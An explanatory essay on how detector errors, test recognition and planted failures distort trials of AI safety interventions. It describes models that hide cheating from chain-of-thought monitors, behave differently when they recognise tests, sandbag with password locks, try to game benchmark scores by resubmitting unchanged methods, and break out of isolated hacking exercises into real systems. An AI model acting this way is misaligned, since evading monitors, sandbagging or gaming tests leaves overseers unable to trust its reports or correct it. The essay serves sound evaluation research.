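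A vaccine can change how well a test detects infection. Coronavirus infection usually produces antibodies to the nucleocapsid, a part of the virus, and the vaccine does not. A blood test for these antibodies can therefore, in principle, reveal past infection in both vaccinated and unvaccinated people. *Antinucleocapsid Antibodies After SARS-CoV-2 Infection in the Blinded Phase* (Follmann, Janes and colleagues, 2022) checked this within the randomised trial of Moderna's vaccine. The test turned positive in only 21 of 52 vaccinated participants with a proven infection, according to NEJM Journal Watch, although it does so in the vast majority of infected people without earlier immunity. If that majority is 90%, a vaccine that prevented no infections would appear, on this test alone, to prevent 55% of them.

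The opposite error occurred in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, where better detection made a drug look harmful. The trial assigned 18,882 men to take either finasteride, which shrinks the prostate, or a placebo for seven years. It stopped early in 2003 because finasteride had cut prostate cancer by 25%, but the original analysis found a small, statistically significant rise in high-grade cancers, the National Cancer Institute reports. An editorial published with the results advised against using the drug for prevention, and few doctors prescribed it for that purpose.

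In *Finasteride Does Not Increase the Risk of High-grade Prostate Cancer*, Redman, Tangen and colleagues reanalysed the data because they suspected that the drug had made biopsies more accurate. Finasteride shrinks the prostate, and a biopsy, which samples only part of the gland, is more likely to find a tumour and grade it correctly when the gland is smaller. Among men with a biopsy result or an earlier diagnosis, the rate of high-grade cancer was 5.8% on finasteride and 4.8% on placebo. Adjusting for men who never had a final biopsy changed the rates to 4.8% and 4.2%, a difference that chance could explain. For 500 of the 2,017 men with cancer, surgeons had removed the whole prostate, so pathologists could grade the tumour directly. When Redman and colleagues used these more reliable labels from both arms, the estimated rates became 6.0% on finasteride and 8.2% on placebo. This is a 27%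 lower risk of high-grade cancer on finasteride, whereas the first comparison had suggested a risk about a fifth higher.

On these figures, biopsies reported about 80% as many high-grade cancers as surgery would have found in the finasteride arm, but only about 51% as many in the placebo arm. The men who had surgery were not a random sample (they were younger, for example), so Redman and colleagues weighted them to resemble the rest. The revised estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the recorded characteristics explain who had surgery. Even so, biopsies worked better in the finasteride arm, and the case for a harmful effect depended on their working equally well in both.

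### Training against the detector

An intervention can lower a detector's sensitivity most directly when developers train the model on the detector's verdicts. An argument from AI alignment research uses round numbers to contrast this with using the detector only to check the finished model.

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training a model, and 90% of them produce a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from those the developer intended. The prior odds of aligned to misaligned are then 10 to 90. Suppose also that the developer has a fairly good test, which 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Finally, suppose the test is easy to evade, so that a slight change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass and leave it just as misaligned.

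The developer could run the test only after training is finished, discard any model that fails, and start again with another idea drawn at random. Out of 100 ideas, 10 give aligned models, of which 9 pass, and 90 give misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. By Bayes' rule, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Only 18 in 100 models pass, so the developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get one that does.

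If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, the chance that the final model is aligned stays near 10%. When training starts towards a misaligned model, the slight change that evades the test can satisfy the penalty long before training makes the much larger change needed to fix the model's goals. This part of the argument is not a theorem, because it depends on the path training takes through the possible models. But it is enough to rule out using Bayes' rule, which assumes that the passing models are a random sample of all models that would pass.

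Without the penalty, the test flags 82 of every 100 models, 81 of them misaligned and 1 aligned. With the penalty, it flags almost none, although the share of models that are misaligned stays close to 90%. In a trial that used this test as its detector, the intervention would therefore appear to have nearly eliminated misalignment.

Real detectors may be worse than this, and aligned models rarer. If only 1% of ideas work, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, then validation raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. This is consistent with the argument, which is only that a developer who detects misalignment doesn't have to choose between stopping development and training against the detector. The developer can also discard the model and try something else, and the value of doing so depends on the quality of the test and the base rate. Another weakness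 is that the argument assumes ideas succeed or fail independently. If all the ideas on the list share one flaw, trying another won't help.

Validating and training are also harder to separate in practice than in the argument. Developers rarely redraw at random. They look at how earlier attempts scored and try something similar to the best one, which slowly optimises against the detector. Even a developer who follows the rules exactly needs a second detector to measure the final failure rate. Every accepted model has passed the original test, so that test's sensitivity among those models is zero, although half of them are misaligned.

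A recent experiment shows how far sensitivity can fall. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, studied a small language model that solves programming problems and sometimes cheats by writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. A monitor reads only the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and flags suspected cheating. The hidden tests supply the truth. One version of the model had learned to keep its cheating out of its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues then retrained it so that its reasoning would reveal more about its answers, in one case with a limit on how far the answers that follow from a given piece of reasoning could change. The last column below is the flag rate that their averages imply:

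| Version of the model | Answers that cheat | Monitor's sensitivity | False-positive rate | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals its cheating | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | about 1.6% |
| Retrained, with the limit | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | about 12.8% |
| Retrained, without the limit | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | about 23.8% |

As cheating falls from 86% of answers to 11%, the flag rate rises about fifteenfold. An experimenter with only the monitor would conclude that retraining had made the model far worse, and that the version that cheats nearly all the time was the safest. The monitor is slightly more likely to flag that version's honest answers than its cheating ones, so J is negative and even the sign of a comparison between flag rates may be wrong.

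Anwar and colleagues chose the concealing version because it cheated often and hid it well, so the 1.4% figure shows what is possible but is little evidence of what is typical. The result comes from one seven-billion-parameter model on one set of problems, and the sensitivity after retraining varied considerably between training runs. The retraining did not use the monitor's verdicts, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to evade. Retraining still changed the monitor's sensitivity by a factor of more than 25, so keeping a detector out of training does not guarantee that it will have the same error rates in both arms.

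### Recognising the test

An intervention can also hide failures without affecting the detector, by making the model recognise tests more often. If the model behaves better because it recognises a test, even a detector that reads every output perfectly will miss failures that would happen in ordinary use. The intervention will then look as though it prevents failures.

Let a be the share of test tasks that the model recognises as tests, and r the share of failures that recognition prevents. If tasks that would end in failure are as recognisable as any others, the failure rate in the test is

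q = p(1 − a·r)

The factor 1 − a·r takes the place of sensitivity. Suppose recognition prevents every failure, so r is 1, and the intervention raises a from 20% to 80% while the failure rate in ordinary use stays at 2%. The failure rate in testing then falls from 1.6% to 0.4%, the same illusory 75% cut as before. If recognition prevents only a tenth of failures, the apparent cut is 6%. An experimenter's concern should therefore depend on whether models recognise tests, whether recognition changes their behaviour, and above all whether the intervention changes either.

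Many models recognise tests to some extent. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models (models with downloadable weights) to sort chat transcripts into tests and real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans in earlier research. Making a model ten times larger added about 0.07, while instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, added between 0.05 and 0.17. Many safety interventions are also further training, so in a trial they could change how well the model recognises tests.

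Part of models' ability to tell tests from real requests is just familiarity with benchmark formats. When Nayan and colleagues varied the format of prompts independently of their purpose, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622 and several of the stronger models dropped to about chance.

Whether recognition changes behaviour is harder to establish. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, tried to manipulate it directly. They compare it to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is watching. In three open-weight models, they trained a probe to tell passages of reasoning that mention a possible test from passages that do not, and then edited the weights to strengthen or weaken the pattern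 that the probe had found. They gave the models 150 harmful tasks that required a tool call, such as forging a transcript from a named university, and counted how often each model made the call:

| Model | Awareness weakened | Unmodified | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

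Qwen3 fits the usual worry, because it carried out twice as many harmful tasks after the edit weakened its awareness. The other two models became more compliant with harmful requests as awareness rose, possibly because such requests seem less serious when they have no real consequences. In the formula, r is positive for Qwen3 and negative for the other two, so an intervention that raises awareness could make one model look safer and another look more dangerous.

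The Qwen3 result is too large for stated awareness alone to explain. If the edit only removed awareness, then awareness had been preventing about half of the harmful actions, so the model must have recognised at least half of the tasks as tests. Yet on two other sets of harmful prompts, the unmodified model mentioned a possible test in only 13% and 23% of its answers. Either it recognised many tests without mentioning them or the edit also changed something else. Abdelnabi and Salem acknowledge that thoughts about being tested often appear in the same sentence as thoughts about the scenario being fictional, and that their method does not separate the two. They also found no significant change in harmful behaviour on the two other sets, which they suspect was partly due to the language model that judged the answers.

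Nayan and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the model, testing four alternative framings of the same harmful requests on 35 models. Of the 140 effects on compliance, 21 were statistically significant. Calling the request hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. Announcing that a grader would assess the answer lowered average compliance by 4.8 points, as one would expect from a model that behaves well when tested. But announcing that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points, which one would not expect from such a model. In a separate experiment on a single model, making the same task hypothetical rather than real reduced outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but the model's answers became more ambiguous, not more compliant. The results also depended heavily on the detector. Scoring the 140 comparisons by keywords instead of with a language model gave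 only one significant effect.

Counting how often each arm mentions being tested may not solve this problem. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that in each of six open-weight models, a probe of internal activations could separate benchmark prompts from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet on 1,000 test prompts, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs did not mention being tested. Prompt by prompt, the correlation between the probe's score and what the model wrote stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction in the activations. There was still some connection between the two, since pushing the activations towards the "test" side made models mention tests more, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

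Their probe may not measure recognition either. The benchmark prompts differed from the real conversations in subject, style and purpose, and the format effects found by Nayan and colleagues suggest that a probe could score well by picking up style alone. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports more direct evidence that recognition can affect a model's behavior without the model mentioning it. The model studied had been trained to behave differently under test. Strengthening its internal signal for the test setting made it act more as it would in a test, without a proportional rise in how often it mentioned a test. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how common it is in models without such training.

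### Evidence that stated awareness changes little

A 2026 experiment on eight open-weight reasoning models found much less cause for concern. The researchers edited the models' chains of thought on four sets of 500 questions, covering harmful requests, opportunities to misbehave, moral dilemmas and political opinions. In one condition, they inserted a sentence about possibly being tested and let the model continue. In the control condition, the inserted sentence was about the model's own thinking and did not mention tests. In another condition, they cut the reasoning off just before its first mention of a test and resampled until the model finished without mentioning one.

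Inserting the sentence a third of the way through the reasoning had almost no effect on the final answers, and removing such mentions had only a small effect. Among unedited answers to the same prompt, those with a mention of testing differed from those without by at most 3.7 percentage points. Inserting the sentence at the start of the reasoning had a larger effect, moving political answers towards a noncommittal position by 11.3 points. This may be because a model settles on its answer early, so later mentions of a test have little influence.

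These results conflict with those of Abdelnabi and Salem less than they seem to, because the two concern different things. Inserting a sentence tests the effect of stating that a task is a test. If the rest of the prompt already reveals the test, the model may recognise it with or without the sentence, and comparing the two conditions would show nothing about recognition. Removing a mention of testing has the same limitation. The models often wrote a new mention after the cut, and many hit the limit of 20 attempts before producing a version without one, which suggests that whatever prompted the first mention was still there. Editing weights or activations acts on the model's internals, but may alter other things along with recognition. Changing the prompt alters the request. For example, forging a transcript from an invented university is arguably less harmful than forging one from a real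 university.

Most of the average change on harmful requests came from Qwen3-32B, the same model whose harmful actions doubled when Abdelnabi and Salem weakened its awareness. Because the two methods are quite different, their agreement is better evidence for an effect in Qwen3 than either result alone. For the other models, the experiment is good evidence that mentions of testing do little by themselves. But the models rarely misbehaved on these questions, so awareness could not have improved their behavior much, and the experiment included no closed models.

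None of these studies compares a model before and after a safety intervention. Even a high rate of recognition leaves the relative effect intact if the rate and r are both equal across the two arms, whereas a modest rate that rises with the intervention distorts it. Experimenters therefore have to measure how their particular intervention changes the rate, rather than rely on general findings about awareness.

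### Defences and their limits

The easiest precaution is to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only to measure the outcome. The developers should not use it to choose between versions of the intervention either, because each choice based on its scores leaks some information about what it misses. A held-out detector can still miss the same failures as the one used in training, so it should draw on different evidence. Keeping the detector secret does not prevent the model from recognizing that it is being tested, and Anwar and colleagues' results show that sensitivity can change a lot without any training on the monitor's verdicts.

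To check whether an effect depends on the model recognizing that it is being tested, an experimenter can run both arms on pairs of tasks that differ only in how much they look like tests. A real effect should be about the same in both settings. Suppose the control arm makes false reports in 2% of tasks in either setting, while the treated arm does so in 0.5% of obviously artificial tasks and 1.9% of natural-looking ones. The large effect in the artificial setting then probably arises because the model recognizes the tests. As a further check, Nayan and colleagues ran byte-identical harmless prompts under different labels to measure how much the results vary through noise alone. The average difference was 0.14 percentage points, far smaller than the framing effects.

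This design requires many tasks, because estimating how an effect differs between two settings takes about four times as many as estimating an effect of the same size overall. It also fails if the natural-looking tasks are not natural enough, since a model that recognises both versions as tests will show no difference between them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that the plausibility of the task influences awareness more than the realism of the surrounding scenario, so adding convincing names and file paths to an implausible request may help less than changing the request. Replaying real conversations partly avoids the problem of unnatural tasks. Keeping only the rollouts that show no awareness can bias the comparison, because the intervention may have changed which rollouts those are.

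Trusted labels from each arm correct for the detector's errors more directly. In the example where sensitivity falls from 80% to 20%, suppose an expert labels a random 500 of the 10,000 tasks in each arm, and the experimenter uses prediction-powered inference to correct each arm separately. This replaces the misleading difference of 1.2 percentage points with an estimate centred on zero and a 95% interval of about 1.3 points either way. That interval is too wide to exclude a real halving of the failure rate, and excluding it would take several times as many labels.

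AI researchers can choose at random which outputs an expert labels, an advantage over Redman and colleagues, because doctors could not choose which men had surgery. The expert should not know which arm an output came from, although a distinctive style may give it away. If the treated agent's reports have become more convincing to people as well as to the detector, the expert's sensitivity will also differ between the arms. Labelling test outputs also cannot reveal failures that didn't happen because the model recognised the test, so finding those failures requires labelling outputs from ordinary use.

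### How far must sensitivity fall?

When nobody can measure the error rates in each arm, it is still possible to calculate how different they would have to be to explain the result away. This is a tipping-point analysis. VanderWeele and Li proved a simple version of it. For an intervention that appears to reduce failures and does not in truth increase them,

p₁ / p₀ ≤ (q₁ / q₀) / min(Se₁ / Se₀, f₁ / f₀)

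The experimenter decides how low sensitivity and the false-positive rate could plausibly be with the intervention, each as a ratio to its value without it, and divides the observed risk ratio by the smaller of these two ratios. The result is an upper bound on the true risk ratio. If the observed failure rate falls by 75%, and neither sensitivity nor the false-positive rate could have fallen by more than half, the true risk ratio is at most 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, so the intervention prevents at least half of the failures. Changes in detection could explain the whole observed reduction only if at least one of the two ratios is as low as the observed risk ratio.

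For a detector with perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 80% in the control arm, the tipping points are:

| Observed cut in flags | Treated-arm sensitivity that would erase the effect |
|---|---|
| 10% | 72% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 8% |

A reported 10% improvement is therefore very weak evidence that the intervention works, since a slight change in the agent's writing style could shift the detector's sensitivity by eight points. Reduced sensitivity alone could explain a 90% improvement only if the detector had become almost useless in the treated arm.

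When specificity is imperfect, the condition is necessary but no longer sufficient, and the full formula gives a better answer. In the earlier example with 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity and a control-arm failure rate of 2%, the flag rate falls from 2.78% to 1.89%. If the intervention had no real effect and only sensitivity changed, sensitivity would have to fall from 90% to about 45% to produce this drop. But the same drop would occur if sensitivity fell only to 70% and the false-positive rate halved to 0.5%. Varying one error rate at a time can make a result seem more robust than it is, so experimenters should vary both together. They should also use the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect instead of the point estimate.

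The calculation doesn't show whether the required change is likely. An experimenter needs comparable cases to judge that. Redman and colleagues tried biopsy sensitivities from 50% to 90%, which they considered a plausible range. The surgical data could not narrow this range, because only men already diagnosed with cancer had surgery. In the vaccine trial, sensitivity among vaccinated people was probably a little under half of what it was among the unvaccinated. An added instruction that was never optimised against any detector seems unlikely to lower sensitivity much more than that, so an observed cut of 75% would probably reflect some real improvement. However, the monitor's sensitivity to the model that had learned to conceal its cheating was less than 4% of its sensitivity to the retrained version. If an intervention could lower sensitivity that much, even an observed cut of 95% would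 be no evidence that failures had become rarer.

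## Testing interventions on models with planted failures

Correcting for detector errors requires cases whose true status is known, and these are scarce when the failure is concealed. Researchers can create such cases by training a model to misbehave in a known way. This is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Researchers then test whether a detector finds the misbehaviour or an intervention removes it. The effect on a planted failure is fairly easy to measure, but it is much harder to know whether the intervention would have the same effect on a failure that nobody planted.

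### Controls, decoys and blinding

A red team of researchers trains some models to have the failure and confirms that it is present using a method the evaluators don't have. These models are positive controls, which a detector should flag and an intervention should fix. The red team also prepares harmless decoys as negative controls. The evaluators, or blue team, receive all the models without labels, apply their detectors or interventions, and record a verdict on each. A referee then reveals the labels and scores the verdicts.

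Without decoys, a blue team could get a perfect score by flagging every model. Decoys also show how an intervention affects models that have nothing to fix. Suppose an intervention against deliberate underperformance raises the scores of affected models by 30 points and those of decoys by 10. If the general benefit is the same in both groups, about 20 of the 30 points come from removing the failure. The blue team must not know which models are decoys, because ordinary mistakes look deliberate to someone who already knows that a model is hiding something.

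### The sandbagging game

A model sandbags when it hides its abilities by underperforming on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., December 2025), by a team mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a blinded game that tested whether evaluators could catch this. The red team submitted five models and a set of tests covering reasoning, programming, hacking exercises, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe. Two of the models sandbagged, one on many tasks and the other only on the hacking exercises. The other three were harmless. The red team had also given some models odd habits likely to raise false alarms.

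In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' activations. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, using up to 16 worked examples per test. It did not learn its phase-one results in between. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for every harmless model. Its overall probabilities were:

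| Model | True status | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model of five correctly in phase one and two of five in phase two. The rules rewarded extreme answers, so the team's percentages are better read as verdicts than as calibrated probabilities. After phase one, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. Training exposed Cedar and lowered the team's suspicion of Maple, but led the team to drop its correct suspicion of Oak. The team had trained Oak on other tasks, seen no improvement in hacking, and run out of time to train it on hacking itself.

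Yew shows why decoys are useful. It was a copy of the blue team's trusted reference, a small model, with extra layers added that did nothing. The team expected the five models to be more capable than the reference, and became suspicious when Yew wasn't.

### Removing a failure without finding it

The blue team's most effective technique was to train a model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model correctly solving a problem, then measure how much the model's score rose. The team did this for each model and test, and Cedar improved sharply across the tests. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak the same way, and its score on the hacking exercises rose by about 35 percentage points.

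Some harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. A large gain was therefore weak evidence that a model had been sandbagging. But both sandbaggers stopped underperforming on the tasks where they received this training, so the intervention worked even though the blue team could not reliably tell which models needed it.

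Removal is easier than detection because it only requires that no model is still underperforming at the end, while detection also requires leaving the harmless models unflagged. A developer who wants to know what its models can do could train all of them this way, and it would not matter if some harmless ones improved. Side effects might matter more for other failures. For example, an instruction that stops false reports could also make an honest agent slower or more hesitant, and measuring that effect would require decoys.

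Taylor and colleagues defined underperformance in a way that let them tell when it was gone. Each sandbagger had a password, a hidden input that unlocked its full performance. To qualify as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 points higher on some test with the password than without it, and the password could not contain any help with the task. The gap also had to be statistically significant on 100 questions by McNemar's test, which compares answers to the same questions. A 10-point gap passes if 15 answers become correct with the password and 5 become wrong, but not if 20 become correct and 10 become wrong.

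Without a password, a low score could mean that a model is hiding an ability or that it lacks one. The password separates the two. Write d for the default score, u for the unlocked score and t for the score after the intervention. The share of the hidden performance that the intervention recovers is

(t − d) / (u − d)

A value of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model performs as well as it does with the password. The denominator is the size of the failure, which experimenters usually cannot observe. Harmless models had no password, so the rules instead required them to score no more than 5 points below the models they were made from.

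For Cedar, the share was always above 1. For Oak it was about 35 / 13, or 2.7, since the password raised its hacking score by only 13 points. At least 22 of Oak's 35 points must therefore have come from something other than what the password unlocked, such as learning the format of the exercises. A model that reaches the unlocked score may therefore still be locked, because it could have learned enough new skill to make up for the lock. A stricter check is to run the trained model with and without the password. If training has removed the lock, the password should make no difference.

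The gains are also somewhat inflated, because the blue team kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 50% throughout training. Each score on a 100-question test would have a standard error of 5 points, so the best of ten independent scores would on average be about 8 points too high. Successive stages of training resemble each other, so the actual bias is smaller. It could still explain part of the 10-point gains in harmless models, but it is too small to explain Oak's 35-point gain.

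Another result from Taylor and colleagues shows that groups can differ on average even when their members can't be reliably identified. In a test they ran only after the game, they added random noise to the weights of the two sandbaggers, which can disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. The best score at any noise level averaged 1.094 times the score without noise on tasks where the models were sandbagging, compared with 1.038 times on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied by about 0.1 from case to case, so a sandbagging case would show a higher ratio than an honest one only about two times in three.

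### What five models can show

Taylor and colleagues warn that the game gives no quantitative guarantees, and exact 95% confidence intervals show how little the counts establish:

| Result | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, phase one | 1 of 5 | 1% to 72% |
| Correct verdicts, phase two | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |
| Sandbaggers caught, phase two | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% |
| Harmless models cleared, phase two | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
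| Sandbaggers restored by one demonstration | 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |

A team that flipped a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, and one or none right 19% of the time. The game is therefore good evidence that a capable team can fail badly, but it doesn't show that the team's methods are worse than guessing.

The evidence for successful removal comes from equally few models. Success on two out of two is compatible with a method that works on only one such model in six. The blue team had also tried the method on two sandbaggers from an earlier practice game, and counting those as successes raises the lower limit to 40%. Even 40% is generous, because all four were versions of the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The evidence for any one model is much stronger. Oak's gain of 35 points on 78 hacking exercises is more than four standard errors, so the training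 clearly worked on Oak, but whether it would work on another model remains uncertain.

An experimenter would need about 60 models with planted failures to estimate a detector's sensitivity to within 10 points if the true value is 80%. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes having AI agents carry out the audits, so that researchers can repeat them easily. A human team can audit each model only once, because afterwards it knows what the planted failure is. But the models also take a long time to build. Marks estimates that an earlier one took 8 to 12 months of full-time work and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3. At that rate, building 60 would take one person at least seven and a half years.

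Auditing the same models repeatedly is no substitute for building more models. In a reply to Marks, the researcher Fabien Roger expects that a method will often succeed either almost always or almost never on a given planted model. If he is right, a thousand audits of five models provide little more information than five audits, just as many rollouts from one training run provide little more than a single rollout.

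### From planted failures to natural ones

An intervention's effect on a planted failure will carry over to the natural one only if the two are alike in whatever determines how they respond to the intervention. This could include what triggers the failure, how many tasks it affects, how firmly training has established it, and whether the model acts by reflex or decides to misbehave after reasoning about its situation. Suppose that training on one demonstration removes every reflexive case of sandbagging but only a fifth of the reasoned ones. A trial on models with planted reflexive sandbagging would show a 100% success rate. If natural cases were half of each kind, the intervention would remove only 60% of them.

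Planted failures used to calibrate a detector must instead leave the same traces in the model's text, reasoning and activations as natural failures do. Otherwise, any correction based on the detector's estimated sensitivity will be wrong. For the same reason, the decoys must resemble unaffected models.

Results may not carry over even from one planted failure to another. In the practice game, the blue team had only 40 person-hours but faced simpler models. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. With four times as many hours in phase one of the main game, it flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The blue team's success depended heavily on how the red team had built the models, so neither result is an estimate of how often evaluators would catch natural sandbagging.

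The effects of interventions also varied. Training Cedar on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Training Oak on one reasoning example raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not raise its hacking score. Earlier researchers had restored the performance of password-locked models by training them not to refuse requests, but the same approach did not help Cedar or Oak. Taylor and colleagues note that the earlier training data was often much closer to the tests. Only training on the task itself worked on both models, but this requires correct demonstrations, which may not exist for open-ended tasks such as research.

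Taylor and colleagues concede that password-locked models may be easier to fix than natural sandbaggers. A model that underperforms for a reason might resist training by performing well whenever it recognised training, which would leave nothing to correct, and continuing to underperform elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, it could avoid producing the good answers that training would strengthen. The success of a single demonstration on two password-locked models therefore probably overstates how well training would work on natural sandbaggers.

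Planted failures could make detection look either harder or easier than it would be with natural ones. The red team trained its sandbaggers directly to underperform, so they did not have to reason about when to do it, and the blue team had no such reasoning to read. A natural sandbagger might have to work this out in its chain of thought, where a monitor could catch it. The planted models may also have had no concept of themselves as underperforming, which would leave less for probes and questions to find. However, Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who replied to Marks, worries that current models are poor at concealing secret aims, so tests of their behaviour look more powerful than they would be against the systems that concern him most. Cedar is a partial exception because it went undetected in phase one, but the red team had built it to do so.

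Tests on models with planted failures are more informative when the detector or intervention fails than when it succeeds. If a detector misses a sandbagging model that a small red team could build, then sandbagging can evade that detector, whether or not natural cases do. If an intervention cannot remove a planted failure that is thought to be easy to remove, it is a poor candidate for harder ones. If it does remove the failure, it still needs testing on natural failures.

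Natural failures discovered later can provide such a test. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises that were meant to be cut off from the internet. Its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. Anthropic then rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model from that incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models took similar actions in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate implies for real systems.

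### Ten failures that nobody planted

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested interventions on failures that models already had. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open-weight models, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's false belief. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and used the scores to decide what to try next.

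For each failure, the agents worked to improve three to five public benchmarks at once. The measure of success on a benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the score is the share of responses without the failure, this equals one minus the risk ratio, which is the relative reduction in failures. It therefore has the same weakness, because false positives make the reduction look smaller than it is. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, although its ordinary average is 63%. A method that closes none of the gap on just one benchmark scores zero overall.

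Across the ten failures, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For deception, the figure was 82% in one run and 85% on average over several. These numbers are somewhat too high because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these 39 attempts became a reported result.

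The improvements also appeared on tests that the agents had not optimised for. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones with Petri. In Petri, one language model improvises conversations meant to provoke the failure and another scores the worst behaviour. The chosen methods did better than no intervention for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

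Petri is the cleanest of these tests because Chen and colleagues did not use it to select the methods. It still relies on a language model as judge, so training that changed how easily the judge detects a failure would distort the result. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri, close to the released model's 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so the 65% is not evidence of success on an unseen test.

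The check for side effects was weak. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on a test of general ability lay entirely below the original model's, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but each drop was small enough to pass. If training had no effect, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times, though the true odds are less extreme because the methods share five base models and the same prompts. These results don't support the claim in Anthropic's summary that the fixes do not degrade capabilities. Chen and colleagues themselves write that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that ability is unchanged.

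Testing on natural failures avoids the problem of transfer, but it requires benchmarks that can detect the failure, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that such benchmarks cover. The same set-up could test how well results on planted failures predict results on natural ones. An experimenter could plant deception in a model that rarely deceives, apply the 150 or so methods to it and to a naturally deceptive model, and check whether the methods rank in the same order on both. If they did, trials on planted failures would be more credible, though the experimenter would still have to assume that the agreement extends to failures no benchmark can detect.

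## How many trials a rare failure needs, and what a clean result shows

A benchmark that detects a failure perfectly can still be too small to show that an intervention made the failure rarer. At a failure rate of 2%, 100 rollouts contain two failures on average, but often none or four. The standard formula for how many patients a clinical trial needs also works for rollouts, provided the rollouts are independent, which is often not the case with language models.

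### Comparing two failure rates

To compare a control arm that fails at rate p₀ with a treated arm that fails at rate p₁, each arm needs about n rollouts, where

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

The z values come from the normal distribution. At 5% significance, a trial of a useless intervention has a 5% chance of appearing to show an effect, and z_α/2 is 1.96. At 80% power, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, and z_β is 0.84. The squared sum is 7.85. For the coding agent whose false reports fall from 2% of tasks to 1%,

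n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

If the rate falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, n is about 23,500. In both cases the two arms together produce about 70 failures, so it is easier to think in failures than in rollouts:

| True cut in failures | Rollouts per arm, starting from 2% | Rollouts per arm, starting from 0.2% | Failures expected in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,300 | 23,500 | about 70 |
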